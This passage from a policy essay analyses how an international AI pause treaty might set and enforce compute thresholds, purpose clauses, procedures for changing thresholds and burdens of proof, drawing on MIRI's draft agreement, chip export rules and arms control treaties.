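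Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a total processing performance of about 2,370 but plenty of fast memory, which is valuable for running models. The government required a license for that chip too in April 2025, then agreed a few months later to grant licenses. Each revision closed a gap only after Nvidia had designed a product to fit it.

MIRI made a similar repair to its proposed limit on unmonitored hardware. The earlier version, *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It, limits only a cluster's computing speed, to that of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues add a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total memory of 16 H100s, and require any cluster that exceeds either limit to be in a monitored facility. An H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory but only about 15% of an H100's speed, so the speed limit alone would allow 106 of them in an unmonitored cluster. The memory limit reduces that to 13.

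The extra limit also affects harmless users. A company running an ordinary chatbot on 14 H20s would exceed it, although together those chips are only about as fast as two H100s. They would need almost two months at full speed to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval for training.

A pause could set limits on compute, pretraining loss and capability test scores, and cover any model that crossed at least one of them. This rule would be harder to avoid than the 2022 chip rule, which applied only when two conditions were met at once. But it would also produce more false alarms, as would a ban on models that pass any of several danger tests. An additional measure is therefore most useful when it addresses a particular way around the existing limits, as the memory limit does.

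### Banning a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, groups dangerous chemicals into lists, each with its own rules. A state may hold at most one tonne of the chemicals on the strictest list, for purposes such as medical research or testing protective equipment. But the convention counts any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

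Chlorine is on none of the lists, because industry and water companies need it, but a bomb filled with chlorine is a chemical weapon. The Novichok nerve agents weren't listed either when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The convention already banned them as weapons because its ban is based on purpose, and member states added them to the lists with effect from 2020.

MIRI's draft also begins by stating its purpose. Scher and colleagues would forbid states to develop superintelligence "by any means" or to permit activities that "materially advance" toward it. A developer who built a superintelligence with 9 × 10^21 FLOP would therefore violate the agreement, even though the run was below every compute threshold. But the draft requires no oversight of such small runs, so this clause would probably matter only if a whistleblower or an intelligence agency provided evidence.

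Purpose is harder to establish for AI than for chemicals. No company can plausibly claim to need tonnes of nerve agent for a small laboratory study. But a company with a powerful general model can say it wants a better programming assistant, and may be telling the truth, even if the same model could help build a superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues include a clause under which AI development that breaks the training limits without explicit authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The clause would apply to a hospital group that, without first getting an exception for medical technology, used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model to read scans. It makes no exception for developers who can show that their aim was innocent.

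Under the presumption, inspectors don't have to prove what a developer intended, and a violator can't excuse a forbidden run as ordinary product development. But the presumption applies only to developers who exceed the limits, so it doesn't stop developers from gaming them. The chemical convention is more useful against gaming because it bans chemicals by purpose, even those on none of its lists.

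A narrower clause could forbid developers from organizing their work to avoid a limit. MIRI's draft already forbids states from breaking up clusters of chips to escape monitoring. A similar rule for training could treat several runs as one if they belonged to a single plan. If a company split a model's training with a subsidiary, inspectors could look for a shared budget or schedule. They would still need to judge intent, but documents and payments could help.

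Negotiators can also define a category by both its purpose and a measurable limit. The Washington treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, and limited its guns so that nobody could classify a battleship with a flight deck as a carrier. An exemption for medical AI could require both a medical purpose and poor performance on tests of general ability.

The main drawback of a broad purpose clause is selective enforcement. Almost any improvement in machine learning, including a university's faster training method, might "materially advance" work toward superintelligence. If a rule covers nearly everyone in the field, officials can choose whom to accuse, and rival states could overlook their own companies while pursuing foreign ones. Scher and colleagues admit that even their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude obviously safe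 systems such as spellcheckers. But they worry that a narrow definition would encourage researchers to develop new kinds of AI outside it.

Precise numbers reduce this danger but don't remove it. In 1936 the Italian cruiser Gorizia put in at Gibraltar for repairs after an accident. British dockyard workers found that it was far over the treaty's weight limit, according to Last Stand on Zombie Island, a military history blog, but the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, never raised the matter with the Italian government.

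### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler defend using compute as an "initial filter". They argue that regulators should attach light, reversible consequences to crude measures and save heavier ones for measures that track risk more closely. A compute threshold would identify models that deserve attention, and capability tests and risk assessments would then determine which safeguards they need. Developers might have to take some precautions at the first stage, such as protecting a model against theft, but could drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary.

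Other regulators work this way. In ecological risk assessments, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and does a more thorough study only if it does. Exceeding the level doesn't prove that a site is dangerous.

Suppose 100 models cross a compute threshold and 5 of them are dangerous. If closer testing costs $1 million per model, regulators can spend $100 million to look for the 5 and let the other 95 go ahead. A ban at the same threshold would stop developers from training any of the 100, so nobody would learn which 95 were harmless.

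The filter argument therefore doesn't justify a pause in which crossing the threshold is itself the offense. Heim and Koessler also hold that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. MIRI's draft does the opposite, banning runs at 10^24 FLOP, while the European Union only imposes extra duties at 10^25. MIRI could reply that a filter works only if there is time to test a model after training and before it causes harm. If one run could produce a system that nobody can control, testing might come too late. This precautionary argument needs its own evidence about how dangerous such a run would be.

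A pause could keep more of the compute threshold's role as a filter by changing what counts as a violation. A developer that reached 10^24 FLOP would have to stop and let inspectors test the model, and would violate the pause only by continuing without permission. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes parts of this approach. It lets an international technical body pause a supervised run if worrying abilities appear. A state that discovers a run above a threshold must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the body's approval.

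Stopping training runs to test the models would spare some harmless ones, but it would work only if the tests were good enough to find the dangerous ones. Inspectors would also face pressure to approve expensive runs already under way. If they approved nearly every run, the pause would become a licensing system.

### Who may change a threshold

Since better algorithms and new training methods weaken a fixed limit, somebody needs the authority to change it. Heim and Koessler recommend a review at least every couple of months. They also describe thresholds that move automatically, for example by matching the training compute of the largest model or a tenth of it. That might suit a reporting law, but under a pause it would reward violations. If a developer illegally trained a model with ten times the permitted compute, everyone's limit would rise.

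Under MIRI's draft, the director-general of the technical body could change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. To last beyond 30 days, the change would need the approval of the Executive Council, where the United States and China would each have a veto. In the earlier version, *Article III* of If Anyone Builds It, the council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. If the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides.

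The older procedure would let other countries tighten the limit over American or Chinese objections. The newer one is probably easier for those two governments to accept, but either government could cause an emergency reduction to lapse. Suppose researchers publish a method that cuts the compute needed for a given model by a factor of ten, and the director-general lowers the ban from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP that day. If either government refuses to extend the change, the limit returns to 10^24 FLOP a month later, and developers can legally train models that used to take 10^25 FLOP.

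Thirty days is fast enough to keep up with ordinary progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls three- to sixfold a year, a fixed limit loosens by about 9% to 16% in a month. The emergency power matters mainly for sudden jumps. A reduction made in response to one should last until the council agrees on a replacement. States might then want a strict test of what counts as an emergency, since one official could otherwise stop legal projects indefinitely.

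National regulators may need faster procedures too. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that Congress could let an agency issue a new threshold before collecting public comments. It also cites a survey in which US agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a fixed interval for doing so. An agreement should also specify what happens to training runs in progress. If the limit drops to 10^23 FLOP after a run has already used 5 × 10^23, the developer should have to stop the run but shouldn't be guilty of a violation.

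### Who judges, and who has to prove what

The Washington treaty barred most changes to the main guns of existing battleships. As guns came to fire over longer distances, navies wanted to rebuild older ships so that their guns could point higher. The United States at first thought the treaty prohibited this, but Britain thought it didn't. The Americans later adopted the British view, according to Naval Gazing. When each party interprets a rule for itself, the one with the stricter interpretation has a reason to relax it, because that interpretation restricts no one else.

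MIRI's draft avoids some of these disputes because inspectors have to approve a monitored run in advance, so a doubtful project does not go ahead. In the more lenient version, *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, the agency can extend its 30-day deadline as often as it likes, but states can appeal against excessive delays. Neither version resolves the harder case of a developer that has already trained a model and denies having crossed the limit. An independent technical panel could rule on the measurements, but in the newer draft the United States or China can veto the technical body's decisions, so either government could protect its own developers.

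The burden of proof can change a treaty's practical limit without changing the number in the text. If the limit is 10^25 FLOP and estimates may be wrong by a factor of two, an accuser who must prove a violation needs an estimate above 2 × 10^25. If the developer must prove compliance instead, it needs an estimate below 5 × 10^24. These two practical limits differ by a factor of four.

Dividing the burden of proof would work better. An accuser could start an investigation by showing an estimate above 5 × 10^24. The developer would then have to produce its training records, which only it has, and a refusal would count against it. Similarly, MIRI's draft lets the technical body reject a run before training starts if it doesn't get enough access to the data.

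If the records reduced the possible error to 30%, only estimates between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 would remain in doubt. States could handle those by consulting each other instead of making accusations, as the superpowers agreed to do for slight breaches of the test ban. The developer would have to stop any training still in progress, and repeated cases would lead to closer supervision. This approach would matter a great deal under MIRI's draft, which lets states take countermeasures, called "Protective Actions", against a dangerous project and includes a dispute process to avoid unnecessary ones.

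A developer can reasonably bear the burden of proof on compute because it can keep good records. It is harder to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, as Heim and Koessler note, or that nobody in the company hoped to build a superintelligence. If a purpose clause put the burden of proof on developers below the compute limits, almost any of them could be in violation whenever an inspector doubted their motives. The accuser should therefore have to prove a forbidden purpose in those cases, even though some guilty developers would escape.
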